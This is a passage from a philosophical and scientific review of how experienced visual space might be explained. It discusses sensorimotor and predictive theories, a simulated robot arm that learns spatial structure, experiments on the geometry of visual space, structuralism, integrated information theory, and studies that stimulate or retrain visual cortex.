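Dennett's account still requires some spatial representation. "More Marilyns" has to apply to the wall and not the ceiling, so the brain must represent where the wall is and how far it extends. A few coordinates would be enough, much as one phrase in the list of stars covered all the dark places.

Critics will say that the wall looks extended to the visitor, in addition to her judging that it is. Dennett denies that there is any fact here beyond her judgements and what she is disposed to say and do. His denial is a claim about consciousness in general, and someone who rejects it can still accept his account of the wallpaper.

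### Imagining without an inner picture

Thompson argues that people who visualise something do not seem to themselves to have a picture in the mind. An inner picture may seem more plausible in imagination than in perception, since someone who visualises a cathedral with her eyes closed has no cathedral in front of her. Kosslyn and Pylyshyn disagree about whether the brain uses picture-like representations when people visualise things, but according to Thompson, both assume that people seem to have such a picture. Kosslyn takes this impression to be at least partly accurate, and Pylyshyn takes it to be misleading.

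Thompson follows the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the description of experience from the first-person point of view. For Thompson, to visualise a cathedral is to entertain a possible experience of seeing one. Someone who looks at a photograph of a cathedral sees a flat object that depicts the building. Visualising the cathedral involves no such object, because she thinks of the building itself as it would look from some viewpoint.

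He argues that ordinary seeing isn't much like looking at a picture either. His test case is a drawing by the physicist Ernst Mach, who lay on a divan with his right eye shut and tried to draw everything in his field of view. A drawing has to stop somewhere on the paper, but people don't see an edge around the visual field.

Dennett accepts that people seem to themselves to be making pictures in their heads, and denies only that they really are. Thompson replies that the belief in inner pictures comes from theory and isn't part of the experience. (Dennett's answer is that "we are all theorists".)

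If Thompson has described visualising correctly, a defender of icons can't appeal to the feeling of looking at one. Thompson leaves it to neuroscience to find out whether the brain has depictive representations that help with imagery. But he also claims to have shown that their format doesn't correspond to what people experience, which seems too strong. Someone who visualises a cathedral experiences one tower as left of the other, and an icon in her brain could produce that experience even if she doesn't seem to see the icon. His account also makes imagined space depend on perceived space, which still needs an explanation.

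### Space as a grasp of movement

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë explain perceived space in terms of what the perceiver knows how to do. When she turns her eyes, the image on her retina shifts, and when she walks towards a house, its image expands. They call such regularities sensorimotor contingencies and think seeing consists in exploring the world with a practical mastery of them.

One of O'Regan and Noë's examples is a straight line. If a viewer's eye moves along the line, the stimulation hardly changes, but if her eye moves across it, the stimulation changes a lot. Her brain can be sensitive to this difference without containing anything straight. O'Regan and Noë give a similar explanation of why a scene looks so detailed. The viewer doesn't need all the detail in her head, because she can look at any part of the scene whenever she wants.

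Mandik accepts that experience represents space but gives a different account of how. He imagines a creature called Tanky that moves on tank treads over a flat plane of squares, some of them nutritious. To find its way back to a nutritious square, Tanky has to know how far it has travelled. In one design, sensors in the treads register how fast they turn. In the other, Tanky has no such sensors but keeps a copy of every command it sends to the treads. As long as the treads never slip, it can work out its position equally well either way. Mandik argues that in the second design, the internal states represent distances because of their effects rather than their causes. He calls this procedural content and thinks human spatial experience has some of it.

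He relies heavily on Paul Bach-y-Rita's work with blind people. Bach-y-Rita connected a camera to a square array of 256 or 400 small stimulators on a person's back. After a few hours of training, people could use it to recognise faces and objects. They reported feelings on the skin when the camera stayed still, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. One trained man threw up his arms and lurched backwards when an experimenter zoomed in without warning, even though the stimulators were low on his back. He hadn't caused the zoom, so control of the camera may matter more for learning to experience things at a distance than for doing so at a given moment.

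Mandik's other human example is a person with paralysed eye muscles. When she tries to look left, the scene seems to jump to the left, although the image on her retina hasn't moved. The command to move her eyes evidently affects where things appear to be. But everything jumps together and keeps its arrangement, so the command doesn't explain why the scene looks spread out.

Mandik also cites a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. One kitten walked around a striped cylinder, pulling along a second kitten that sat in a gondola and received almost the same visual input. Only the kitten that walked learned to avoid an apparent drop. The passive kitten may not have seen the depth, or may have seen it without knowing how to respond.

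Pautz notes that a completely paralysed person presumably still sees a spread-out world. A sensorimotor theorist can answer that she still knows how things would change if she moved. But her brain has to store that knowledge, and storing it for a whole scene may require a structure that corresponds to the scene's layout.

### A robot arm that works out space

Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, asked whether the structure of space is present in the raw signals of a robot that knows nothing about space. They simulated an arm that moves in a plane and has three segments, each one unit long. Four motors set the angles of its joints, and a simple eye at the tip has six light receptors. The eye looks at an object made of ten points of light. The robot has access only to four motor values, *m*, and six sensory values, *s*. The state of its surroundings, *e*, determines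 how these are related:

*s* = φₑ(*m*).

The robot first groups together motor states that produce the same sensory state whatever the surroundings are like. The arm has four joints, but three numbers are enough to specify the eye's position and direction, so the arm can bend in many ways without moving the eye. Laflaquière and colleagues call each group a point of view.

Points of view aren't purely spatial, since the robot would also have a new one each time it adjusted the sensitivity of its eye, if it could do that. To isolate the spatial changes, the researchers used an idea from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. When the object moves one unit to the right, the sensory state changes, but the robot can restore the original state by moving its eye one unit to the right. When the points of light change arrangement, no movement of the arm will restore it. So the robot can treat a change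 as a displacement if it can cancel that change by moving. The researchers moved the object around a grid of about 4,000 positions, and the arm compensated for 648 of them. Nearly all the others would have required the eye to move out of reach or into a zone near the base that the method left out.

Next, the robot measures how far apart two points of view are by how much the joint angles differ between them. Each point of view is a whole set of motor states, so the distance is the largest gap between any state in one set and the nearest state in the other. When Laflaquière and colleagues used these distances to plot the points of view in three dimensions, the points formed a tube. Positions that were neighbours in the outside world were also neighbours on the tube, so the robot had captured the topology of the space it could reach. But equal steps in the outside world had unequal lengths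 on the tube, because the joints must turn more in some places than in others to move the eye the same distance.

The robot can correct the lengths by using the object's movements as a standard. Suppose the object moves one step to the right, and cancelling this takes a motor change of 0.4 from one starting point and 0.8 from another. Both changes compensate for the same movement, so the robot gives them the same length, their average, 0.6. It does this for every movement on the grid, fits the points of view into two or three dimensions so that the lengths are consistent, and repeats the process ten times. In two dimensions, the result was a flat, regular grid that matched the real positions very closely. The shortest routes the robot planned curved in the outside world before the correction and were straight afterwards.

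The simulation shows that the robot's signals contain this structure, but not that a naive robot would find it. To save computing time, Laflaquière and colleagues calculated the compensating movements from the arm's known geometry and the object's true displacement. They also never let the object rotate, so the robot didn't classify rotations of its own eye as spatial. The space it recovered was made up of positions for its eye, not the layout of the objects around it.

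The researchers accept that if a robot could adjust the sensitivity of its eye, brightness would become an extra dimension of its space, because the robot could cancel a change in the lighting. They think this extra dimension would still be useful to the robot. But it makes the theory less convincing as an account of experienced space, because people can roughly cancel a change in the lighting by putting on sunglasses, yet brightness doesn't feel like a direction to them.

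The robot also ends up with an internal representation of space. Laflaquière and colleagues say that it doesn't strictly need the map, because the distances between points of view are enough, and that its spatial knowledge consists in its ability to predict the effects of its movements. But the 209,628 distances between the 648 points together have the same structure as the distances outside, which Lehar would call a functional isomorphism. Fitting the points into a low-dimensional map also made the corrected distances consistent with each other. So although the robot starts without anything like a picture of space, it acquires a structure that could serve much the same purpose.

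### Space as the content of a predictive model

According to predictive processing theorists, the brain has a model of what is causing its sensory input. It uses the model to predict the input and revises the model when the prediction is wrong. How much it revises depends on how reliable it takes the model and the input to be. Suppose the model places a star 10 degrees to the right, while the signal from the eyes places it at 14 degrees. If the brain treats the signal as three times as reliable as the model, the new estimate is

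(1 × 10 + 3 × 14)/(1 + 3) = 13 degrees.

A full model would contain many estimates like this, at levels that range from edges to whole objects. The simplest explanation of the constantly changing input is usually that a person is moving through a stable three-dimensional scene, so the model represents this. On this view, experienced space is part of the model's content. A dreamer can experience it too, because her model keeps running when there is little input to correct it.

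Active inference, which Rudrauf's agents loosely follow, adds action, as when someone turns her head to check where the star is. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has combined predictive processing with the sensorimotor theory. He suggests that an object seems really present when the model includes predictions of how the input *would* change if the perceiver moved. This makes O'Regan and Noë's practical mastery part of an inner model, which they hoped to do without. Other supporters of active inference want less representation. Friston sometimes says that an organism *is* a model of its surroundings rather than has one, and some philosophers conclude that it doesn't need an inner description of them.

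The neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz takes the opposite view, which he calls neurorepresentationalism. He holds that conscious experience is the brain's best guess about the body and its surroundings. The guess combines information from several senses in a single spatial layout, and an animal needs it to plan what to do. Pennartz is closer to Lehar and Rudrauf than to Noë, since he thinks the brain has to build a rich representation of the scene.

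The basic idea of predictive processing doesn't settle this disagreement. The calculation above treats the star's direction as a single number, and the answer would be 13 degrees whether the brain stored that number as a place on a map or as an entry in a list. A map might be more efficient when the brain has to predict the input at every point on the retina. But anyone who thinks the map's layout is why experience feels spatial needs another argument.

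### Could an isolated brain experience space?

Haun and Tononi describe a dream of a starry sky, which is difficult to account for on theories that explain experienced space by the perceiver's relations to the world. Tye and Dretske can say that the dreamer's brain states evolved to track shapes, and a sensorimotor theorist can appeal to the dreamer's past experience of moving around. Neither reply works for a brain with no past, such as the one Pautz imagines. In his example, part of a brain comes into existence by chance, without eyes or a body, and spends five minutes in exactly the state your brain is in when you look at a tomato. Ned Block thinks it would have the same experience as you. On Tye and Dretske's view, it would have no experience, because none of its states tracks anything.

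Pautz (2014), in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, says that controversial intuitions about brains in vats don't easily refute externalism, and that psychophysics and neuroscience provide better evidence against it. Blue looks more like purple than like green, but the way blue things reflect light is, if anything, more similar to the way green things do. Activity in the visual area V4 matches the experience better, because colours that look alike produce similar patterns there. Researchers have also found that brain activity matches experience better for smells.

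These results suggest that the brain, not the outside world, gives colour and smell experiences their structure. Pautz thinks the simplest view is that the same is true of spatial experience. However, the physical layout of a scene matches how it looks much better than the physics of reflection matches how colours look, so the evidence from colour gives only limited support to internalism about space.

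Internalists also have to explain how the isolated brain could experience something round. Pautz's puzzle goes roughly as follows:

1. The brain's experience is of something round, because it would match the world only if something round were there.
2. So the brain stands in a relation to roundness, the relation of representing it.
3. Nothing round has ever caused the brain's state, and the state doesn't lead to any behaviour. With different wiring, triangles could have caused it, or even bits in a computer.
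4. So this relation isn't tracking, a disposition to behave or any of the other physical relations that philosophers have used to explain representation.

An internalist could simply list which brain state represents which property, with one representing roundness, another squareness, and so on. Pautz objects that a list based on actual brains would leave out possible creatures with different brains. And many lists would give the same pairings for humans but different ones for an alien, with nothing to determine which list is right.

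Pautz's own solution is that representing is a basic relation, which nobody can define in simpler physical terms, but that the brain's state still determines what it represents. He compares this determination to the way an apple's being red makes it coloured, and calls his position the internal grounding view. The view allows internalists to remain physicalists but doesn't explain why one pattern of neural firing goes with roundness and another with squareness.

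Papineau would reject (1). He thinks experience has a rich internal structure, including elements that persist over time somewhat as objects do, but that this structure has no essential connection to anything outside. Pautz (2023) argues against him using the experience of an orange moving slowly to the right. It is hard to believe that someone could have exactly this experience without its being an experience of something round and moving. If Papineau wants to say the structure is spatial in some purely internal sense, he needs an account of that structure, as Lehar does.

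David Chalmers thinks physics gives us little reason to believe that things outside us have the spatial properties we experience. If he is right, Tye and Dretske can't explain experienced roundness as a property the brain tracks, because nothing has that property. But an internalist who agreed with Chalmers would still have to solve Pautz's puzzle.

### Can anyone experience colour without extension?

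A different argument against externalism concerns ordinary colour experience. In 1709, George Berkeley wrote that he could not conceive of colour without visible extension. Morgan turns this into a principle he calls Berkeley's Law: in creatures with perceptual systems like ours, every experience of colour is also an experience of something extended. Philosophers call such limits on possible experiences laws of appearance.

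The law holds even in some cases that look like exceptions. A star looks like a very small patch, and people who see colours when they hear sounds describe coloured shapes that move around. RM, a patient with brain damage, could name the colours of letters but couldn't say where the things he saw were. Yet he described seeing a line in a letter and "how it comes up and fits in", which suggests that he still had some experience of extension.

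Thoughts don't obey Berkeley's Law, since a person can believe that something is red and have no beliefs about its size or shape. Morgan argues that the tracking theory can't explain why experiences do. He imagines the Treeple, intelligent creatures that grow out of the ground. Silent, odourless red predators eat their leaves, so the Treeple evolved an internal state that is triggered by red light and makes them raise their branches and camouflage themselves. All the predators are the same size, and the Treeple never needed to detect shape or extension. Under the tracking theory, the state should therefore be an experience of red without extension, which Berkeley's Law rules out.

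A tracking theorist could say that the state represents a predator and not a colour. In response, Morgan adds blue predators that eat fruit instead of leaves and require a different defence, so the Treeple have to tell the colours apart. She could also say that their experience of red isn't visual. Morgan replies that, in his example, the relevant parts of their brains are intrinsically like human visual areas, so the law should apply to them. Finally, she could reject the law, which rests mainly on what people find inconceivable.

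Morgan's reply about brain areas makes his argument less persuasive to externalists. They think two creatures can have the same internal states but different experiences, so they have no reason to expect the law to hold for every creature whose brain resembles ours. They could accept it for humans, whose visual systems evolved to track colour and extension together, but deny it for the Treeple.

Morgan's own explanation of the law brings back the icon. Suppose that visual experience has the format of a map, and that *r* stands for red:

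```
r  .  .
.  r  .
.  .  r
```

This map represents a red diagonal line. As in Quilty-Dunn's theory of icons, a colour has to appear somewhere, which would explain the law. Pautz objected to explanations of this kind because we know the law by reflecting on experience, whereas the format of vision is a speculative empirical matter. Morgan answers that experience can depend on facts about the brain that reflection doesn't reveal. Pautz also doubted that every possible creature with experiences uses icons, but Morgan restricts the law to creatures like us.

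The map doesn't need a physical layout. Morgan suggests that two cells could count as close together if the system needs little time, or few steps, to process them together. Closeness in this sense depends only on the brain, so he concludes that the brain determines the spatial content of experience, even if *r* gets its meaning by tracking red things. An externalist might say that each cell gets its position from the place outside that it tracks. Morgan doubts that this would explain the law, because we can imagine creatures whose cells track a colour's presence but not its place.

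Processing times alone can't explain spatial content either. They would put the cells in some order, but a system could use the same order to represent the pitch and loudness of sounds. Tracking may make it an order of places. A theorist could then use the map's format to explain why every colour must have a position, and the brain's history of interacting with the world to explain why these positions are in space.

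## What structure experienced space has, and when a matching structure explains it

Lehar, Rudrauf and Tononi all explain experienced space by something in the brain that shares its structure, but they disagree about what that structure is. The edges of a straight road bow outwards in Lehar's ball but stay straight in Rudrauf's field. Haun and Tononi mostly describe which regions contain or overlap which others. Psychologists have been trying to measure the geometry of visual space for more than a century.

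### Measuring visual space

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the oldest proposal in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He reasoned that we can't tell by sight alone how far away things are, so they look as they would if they all lay on a sphere around the eye. If you stand on an open plain, for example, you can trace a triangle along the horizon from north to east, up to the point overhead, and back down to the north. Each side looks straight as you follow it, and the sides meet at right angles, so the triangle's angles add up to 270 degrees instead of the usual 180.

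*Thomas Reid's Geometry of Visibles* (2002) concludes that Reid has a fair claim to have discovered a non-Euclidean geometry, decades before the mathematicians. But his geometry, that of a sphere, describes directions from the eye, which would have the same geometry however things looked. Meadows, in *Contemporary arguments for a geometry of visual experience*, accepts that the sphere matches what Reid called "visibles" but denies that anything follows about experience. *Conventionalism in Reid's 'Geometry of Visibles'* (2003) adds that any geometry of vision depends on conventions, especially about measurement. For example, counting two gaps as equal when they span the same angle at the eye gives Reid's sphere, but other rules for equality give other geometries.

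In 1913 the psychologist Walter Blumenfeld set up two rows of small flames in a dark room, running away from the viewer. The farthest pair stayed in place, and the viewer had the others moved sideways. In one task, the two rows had to look straight and parallel. In the other, each pair of flames had to look as far apart as the farthest pair. Both tasks have the same solution in Euclidean geometry, but all four people who completed both set the rows farther apart in the equal-distance task than in the parallel task.

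The mathematician Rudolf Luneburg argued in 1947 that visual space must therefore be hyperbolic, meaning it has constant negative curvature, somewhat like a saddle. In such a space, straight lines that start out parallel spread apart. If the parallel rows were lines of this kind, they would be closer together at the near end than at the far end, while the equal-distance rows would keep the same gap.

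Erkelens (2015), in *The Perspective Structure of Visual Space*, fitted the same results with a flat space, using a projective transformation like Rudrauf's, in which parallel lines meet at a finite distance. With the meeting point 74 centimetres from the viewer, the model's parallel rows were within about 5 millimetres of people's average settings. For the equal-distance rows, he assumed that people also adjust each gap for its apparent depth, and the fit was about as good. So Blumenfeld's results don't require a curved space. However, the model places everything the viewer can see within 74 centimetres, whereas people looking along real railway tracks judge the vanishing point to be hundreds of metres away. Erkelens accepts that his model predicts only the ratios of perceived distances, not the distances themselves.

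Wagner, Hatfield and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiating between Affine and Perspective-Based Models for the Geometry of Visual Space*, tested two flat models against each other. They taped five squares to a corridor floor and had people adjust a cardboard wedge to match each corner. If vision compressed depth by a fixed factor, the squares would look like rectangles and every corner would still look like a right angle. If vision followed perspective, the near corners would look smaller than 90 degrees and the far ones larger. Under both models, the four angles would add up to 360 degrees.

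The near corners looked smaller than the far ones, as the perspective model predicts, but most of the far corners also looked smaller than 90 degrees. In the second of two experiments, the angles added up to about 365 degrees for a square half a metre away and about 316 degrees for one 8 metres away. (The paper's two tables of results seem to be swapped, so these totals come from the one that matches its description of the second experiment.) Wagner and his colleagues suggest that visual space may become more negatively curved with distance. But people judged the corners one at a time, and the total is evidence of curvature only if all four judgements describe the same figure.

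The geometry also varies with the person and the task. In *The visual perception of long outdoor distances*, Norman, Lewis and colleagues (2024) had 16 people direct an experimenter to place cones along a pavement so that each gap looked as long as the 17 metres to the first cone. One person's last gap was about 44 metres, so distant stretches looked much shorter to them than they were. About half showed compression like this, to varying degrees, and the others were fairly accurate.

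Norman and his colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people arranged poles in a field to form triangles that looked equilateral. When the fixed side was 2 metres long, the settings fitted a space with positive curvature, like the surface of a sphere. When it was 15 metres long, the same people's settings fitted a hyperbolic space. Two participants, including Norman, made large triangles that fitted Euclidean geometry instead, but in a different task in the same field they matched about 6 metres of depth to 4 metres of width.

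### One space or many answers?

These results could mean that visual space changes with the circumstances, or that there is no such space. Smeets and Brenner (2023) defend the second conclusion in *The cost of aiming for the best answers*. Their best example is a version of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. Three evenly spaced dots divide a line into halves, and the arrowheads make one half look longer. But the dots still look evenly spaced when the viewer compares them with marks above and below. Reversing the arrowheads changes the apparent length, while the dots seem to stay put. No curved space can explain this, because the distance between two points can't change while everything else about their positions stays the same.

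Smeets and Brenner argue that the brain estimates properties such as how long a line is and where it ends separately, using whatever information is best for each, rather than building one consistent representation of the scene. These estimates needn't be consistent with each other. For example, after people look at a waterfall for a while, the rock beside it seems to move upwards without seeming to get any higher.

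Other researchers want to keep the concept of visual space. Wagner and his colleagues think it changes with context, so any statement about its geometry applies only to particular conditions. In *The extent of visual space inferred from perspective angles*, Erkelens likewise suggests that rival models may describe different environments. *A Riemannian Geometry Theory of Three-Dimensional Binocular Visual Perception* attributes the inconsistencies to thought interfering with perception, and *Geometric Constraints of Visual Space* argues that visual space has one fixed geometry in people with normal vision. Thought probably affects some of these judgments, since people know that corridors have parallel walls. But if a theorist attributes every conflicting result to thought, no experiment could count against a fixed geometry.

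The Müller-Lyer result is a particular problem for Lehar. His bubble is supposed to match experience point by point, and a solid model can't contain a line that is both longer than another and the same length, although a list of statements can include both claims. Lehar could reply that the viewer never experiences both at once, because the model changes as she turns her attention from the line to the dots. He would then have to explain why her attention should stretch the model. Rudrauf's model has an adjustable depth setting, which helps explain differences between people and scenes but not conflicting answers about one drawing.

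The results are less damaging to theories about order and containment. Nobody in these experiments reported that the farthest cone looked nearer than the first one, or that a corner of a square lay outside it. Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, point out that inclusion, connection and fusion, the relations in Haun and Tononi's account, correspond to the structure of a topological space. Such a space has regions that overlap and contain one another but need not have distances. Haun and Tononi also define size and distance, but these depend on the grid's connections and state, not on which question someone asks, so they would have to say that people's judgments of length draw on something besides the grid.

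### Nine coins in a drawer

Suppose that researchers agreed on the structure of experienced space. Finding the same structure in the brain might still be too easy. Take nine coins lying loose in a drawer, name them *a* to *i*, and write the names in a square:

```
a  b  c
d  e  f
g  h  i
```

Call two coins "linked" if their names are next to each other in a row or column. There are twelve linked pairs, which correspond exactly to the pairs of neighbouring places in a three-by-three patch of sky. Without moving the coins, we could have written their names in a different order and linked different pairs. In total, 45,360 different sets of links match the patch equally well. We could also link the coins in a ring to match nine hues around a colour circle.

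In mathematics, a relation between things is a set of pairs. Any nine distinct states of a brain, or of anything else, therefore have the structure of a three-by-three grid under some relation. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world and not the nature of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has enough members, so Russell's view would leave us knowing only how many things there are. Similarly, we learn very little from the claim that something in the brain is isomorphic to experienced space until the theorist specifies which relations count.

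### Similar experiences, similar brain states

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman suggested in 1970 that the relevant relations are similarities. In what they called second-order isomorphism, the brain state that represents a square need not be square, but it should be more like the brain state for a rectangle than like the one for something quite different. They contrasted this with first-order resemblance, in which a brain state shares a property with the thing it represents, as a round patch of active neurons would with a ball. They asked people to judge how similar fifteen US states were in shape, sometimes from outlines and sometimes from names alone, and the two sets of judgments agreed closely.

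A simple example shows how this could work for places. Suppose that three neurons fire at the following rates when a star appears on the left, in the middle or on the right:

| Place of the star | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If we treat each row as a point with three coordinates, the middle pattern is 4.7 units from both the left and right patterns, which are 7.1 units from each other. In these patterns, the middle place falls between the other two, wherever the neurons are in the brain. A theorist still has to choose which neurons to include and how to measure similarity, but can't rearrange the firing rates at will, as one could the links between the coins.

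Neurophenomenal structuralists, such as Holger Lyre and Sascha Fink, apply this idea to experience. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) describes their view that relations to other experiences define each experience, and that relations between brain states mirror these relations. Researchers can build a quality space by collecting many judgments of how alike colours look and placing similar colours close together. Hues form a ring in this space, although the wavelengths of light lie along a line, so the ring isn't simply a copy of the physics.

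The next step is to look for brain activity with the same arrangement, like the V4 activity that Pautz cites. Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, contrast V4 with V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Researchers can also use V1 activity to work out which colour someone is seeing, but that activity lacks the structure of the quality space, which suggests that colour experience depends on V4 rather than V1. Fleming and Shea stress that someone can use this method without accepting that relations are all there is to an experience.

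They also distinguish two ways a quality space might affect how things feel. On the "instantiated relations" view, a person experiences only the relations between things she is experiencing, such as the contrast between a red star and a white one. On the "whole-structure" view, the experience of red depends on the entire space of possible colours, including those not in view, so a creature that could only ever see one kind of flash would not experience it as having any particular colour.

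The difference may matter less for space than for colour. A viewer rarely sees every hue at once, but she sees all the places in a dark sky together, so even on the more modest view she can experience each place in relation to all the others.

The method is harder to apply to space. Blumenfeld's experiments with flames and Norman's with cones are the spatial equivalent of comparing colours, but the resulting structure depends on the task, so it is unclear which structure researchers should look for in the brain.

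### Structures that the brain uses

Paßler and Doerig argue that a close match isn't enough even when researchers know what to look for. Scientists can measure the structure of experience only through what people say and do. If a brain structure mirrored experience but didn't shape behaviour in a way that preserved this structure, the structuralist couldn't explain why people's reports match their experience. So structuralists who want evidence have to look for brain structures that do shape behaviour in this way. Paßler and Doerig turn this into four criteria:

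- Sensitivity: changes to the structure must affect later processing. If a surgeon moved a neuron to another part of the cortex and kept its connections the same, the rest of the brain would carry on as before. The physical layout of retinotopic cortex therefore fails.
- Organization: similar states must have similar effects. In the American Revolution, Paul Revere's allies used one lantern to signal that the British were coming by land and two to signal by sea, which was an arbitrary code. A lantern that shone more brightly for a larger army would have been an organised one.
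- Exploitation: later processes must use the relations between states. Suppose that they respond only to the most active neuron in the table above. The three patterns become (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), each 7.1 from the others, and the middle place is no longer between the other two. A scientist could still find the original structure in the neurons, but the brain would not be using it.
- Contextualization: the surrounding processing must settle what the dimensions stand for. A two-dimensional set of brain states could represent colours, from red to green and from blue to yellow, or emotions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited.

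The sensitivity criterion counts against the view that the physical arrangement of neurons makes experience feel spatial. Moving a neuron farther away would delay the signals it receives slightly, but only because the fibres would be longer, and a surgeon could in principle correct for the delay. The criterion is compatible with the view that the *connections* in retinotopic cortex matter. Even the shuffled table of places described earlier would meet it if later processes used the table's rows as neighbours.

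The main argument supports a conclusion about evidence. A structure that never affected behaviour might still give experience its character, but nobody could discover this from behaviour. The argument also assumes that, under normal conditions, reports preserve the structure of experience. This is plausible for colours but harder to accept for space, because people's reports of length and position don't fit one structure. Structuralists could look for a separate brain structure behind each kind of judgment, but they would then need to explain why all these judgments seem to be about one field.

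### Structures that exist for the system itself

Integrated information theorists answer the problem of the coins differently. They argue that the links between the coins exist only on paper, whereas the connections in a grid of neurons are causal. Of the 45,360 ways to arrange nine units as a grid, only one matches the actual wiring. The match with experience isn't automatic, as Haun and Tononi's scrambled network showed.

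The relations must also be intrinsic, so they can't depend on something outside the system reading it. Haun and Tononi could therefore extend their point about the camera's sensor to cases where a later brain process reads a pattern in visual cortex, unless that process is part of the same conscious system.

Paßler and Doerig object that causal structure can change without affecting what people report. If an experimenter briefly inhibits a neuron that is already silent, nothing downstream changes, yet integrated information theory implies that the experience changes. The objection is strongest when the inhibition is brief, since disabling the neuron permanently would probably affect reports the next time a star appeared in the part of the sky it responds to. But defenders of the theory already accept that experience and report can differ. The two sides disagree about whether a theory may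 posit differences in experience that can't be detected from reports.

Restricting the relevant structures to those the brain uses makes structuralism much easier to test. Fleming and Shea suggest changing patterns of activity by brain stimulation or training and checking whether people's experience of similarity changes too. The restriction also explains why a set of brain states represents places, because the brain uses them to direct the eyes and hands. However, it makes the spatial character of experience depend on processes outside the area that contains the structure. Its implications for Pautz's isolated brain, whose states lead to no behaviour, are also unclear. Nor does use account for consciousness. Laflaquière's simulated robot used the distances between its points of view to plan routes, but this alone gives us little reason to think it experienced space.

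If causal structure is enough, the isolated brain, the dreamer and the dark sky are no longer puzzles. But then context can't determine what a grid's dimensions represent. If the brain used a grid with the same connections to represent pitch and loudness, integrated information theory implies that the experience should still feel extended like the sky. Newman's problem also returns in a new form, because causes and effects hold between units, and we have to decide whether those units are neurons, parts of neurons or groups of neurons. Barrett and his colleagues say the theory's procedure for choosing the units has no definite answer for a real brain.

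## Whether changing visual cortex changes experienced space

Retinotopic cortex is a good place to try Fleming and Shea's suggestion of changing brain activity and checking whether experience changes. If the wiring of that cortex gives experience its extent, then damaging or rewiring one part should make the matching part of the visual field look larger or smaller. If the brain instead infers the layout of a scene from all its evidence, it should be able to correct for most local changes.

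### Perceived size and the amount of visual cortex

In 2006, Scott Murray, Huseyin Boyaci and Daniel Kersten published a brain-scanning experiment on a size illusion. People saw two identical balls in a picture of a corridor, one near and one far away. The far ball looked larger and activated a larger area of V1, although both balls filled the same angle at the eye. So the activity in V1 depended on how large the ball looked, not just on the size of its image on the retina.

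We would expect this if the spread of activity in V1 made things look large or small. But V1 probably can't work out by itself that one ball is farther down the corridor. Higher areas may estimate the ball's size and send signals back to V1. The larger patch of activity would then be a result of the estimate, and might not be what makes the ball look large.

The surface area of V1 varies a lot from person to person. In 2011, Samuel Schwarzkopf, Chen Song and Geraint Rees reported that people with a smaller V1 were more strongly affected by two illusions in which the surroundings change an object's apparent size. One explanation is that the neurons for an object and its surroundings are closer together in a small V1, so they influence each other more. The finding concerns how two objects compare in size, and doesn't imply that people with a small V1 experience a smaller sky.

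There is also good reason to doubt that more cortex simply means more experienced space. The centre of gaze takes up far more of V1 than an equally large patch near the edge of the visual field, yet a coin doesn't look many times bigger when someone looks straight at it. An integrated information theorist could reply that experienced size depends on the connections between neurons as well as their number, but would then have to show that the connections compensate by the right amount.

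In these experiments, the map in V1 might just reflect the image on the retina. In *Topographic mapping of visual sensations in a completely blind individual*, Breedlove and Dowdle (2024) ruled this out by studying a woman who had lost her sight to retinal degeneration and now has visual sensations of things she touches. When she picks up a mug, for example, she sees a mug. They had her move a 3D-printed wedge and bar around in a scanner, with 16 positions for the wedge and nine in each direction for the bar. The map in her visual cortex had much the same layout as a sighted person's. The study had only one participant, and she knew where her hands were, so the map could reflect that knowledge as well as what she saw.

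### Stimulating and retraining the cortex

Stimulating visual cortex gives better evidence of cause and effect. In 1968, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin described a blind woman with electrodes implanted over her visual cortex. A weak pulse through one electrode usually made her see a small spot of light. Different electrodes produced spots in different places, roughly matching the standard maps of visual cortex. When she moved her eyes voluntarily, the spots moved with them.

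Activity at a place in the cortex can make a light appear in a particular direction relative to the gaze. To place that light in the room, the brain must also account for where the eyes are pointing. But the pulse that triggers the activity doesn't seem to create any space. In an example from Grasso and colleagues, the words on a page similarly make certain regions stand out without creating them.

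In 2017, Song, Haun and Tononi tried to change the connections instead. They repeatedly flashed two points together in different parts of the visual field. Neurons that are active together tend to strengthen their links, so they expected the training to strengthen the sideways connections between the corresponding parts of the cortex. Afterwards, the two trained locations looked closer together, and so did untrained locations farther out on either side. The effect was much weaker when the trained locations were very close together, or too far apart for the sideways connections to reach.

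The result fits Haun and Tononi's account of distance fairly well. In the row of five units described earlier, A and D are too far apart to form a distinction. A new link between them would probably create one, so the smallest distinction that includes both would no longer include B and C. Grasso and colleagues say the experiment suggests that a change in connectivity alone can reshape experienced space.

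That goes further than the evidence, because nobody measured the connections. The training could instead have changed how later areas estimate distance. A predictive processing theorist could say that points that flash together probably belong to the same object, so the brain learns to expect them to be near each other. This would explain the main effect, but it less easily explains why the untrained places also seemed closer, or why the effect depended on the reach of the sideways connections. The experiment is some evidence for integrated information theory (IIT), but strong evidence would require measuring the connections directly.

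### Rival theorists agree on tests

IIT had already been tested in an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design experiments together and record their predictions in advance. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) reported results from 256 people who looked at clearly visible images while researchers recorded their brain activity. The results fitted some predictions of each theory and seriously challenged others. IIT's supporters had expected lasting synchrony between early visual cortex and areas that respond to categories such as faces, because causal relations should join a face to its place in the visual field. The consortium didn't find it. IIT's supporters replied that the synchrony might occur at a different frequency. This is possible, but allowing other frequencies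 makes the original prediction less risky than it seemed.

A second collaboration, INTREPID, tests whether the visual field would look larger or smaller if the cortex were different, which the Cogitate experiments didn't test. It sets IIT, represented by Tononi, against two predictive processing theories, Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism and Friston's active inference. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Adversarial collaboration to test contrasting predictions* lists a grant of $3,854,199 for the three years from March 2022.

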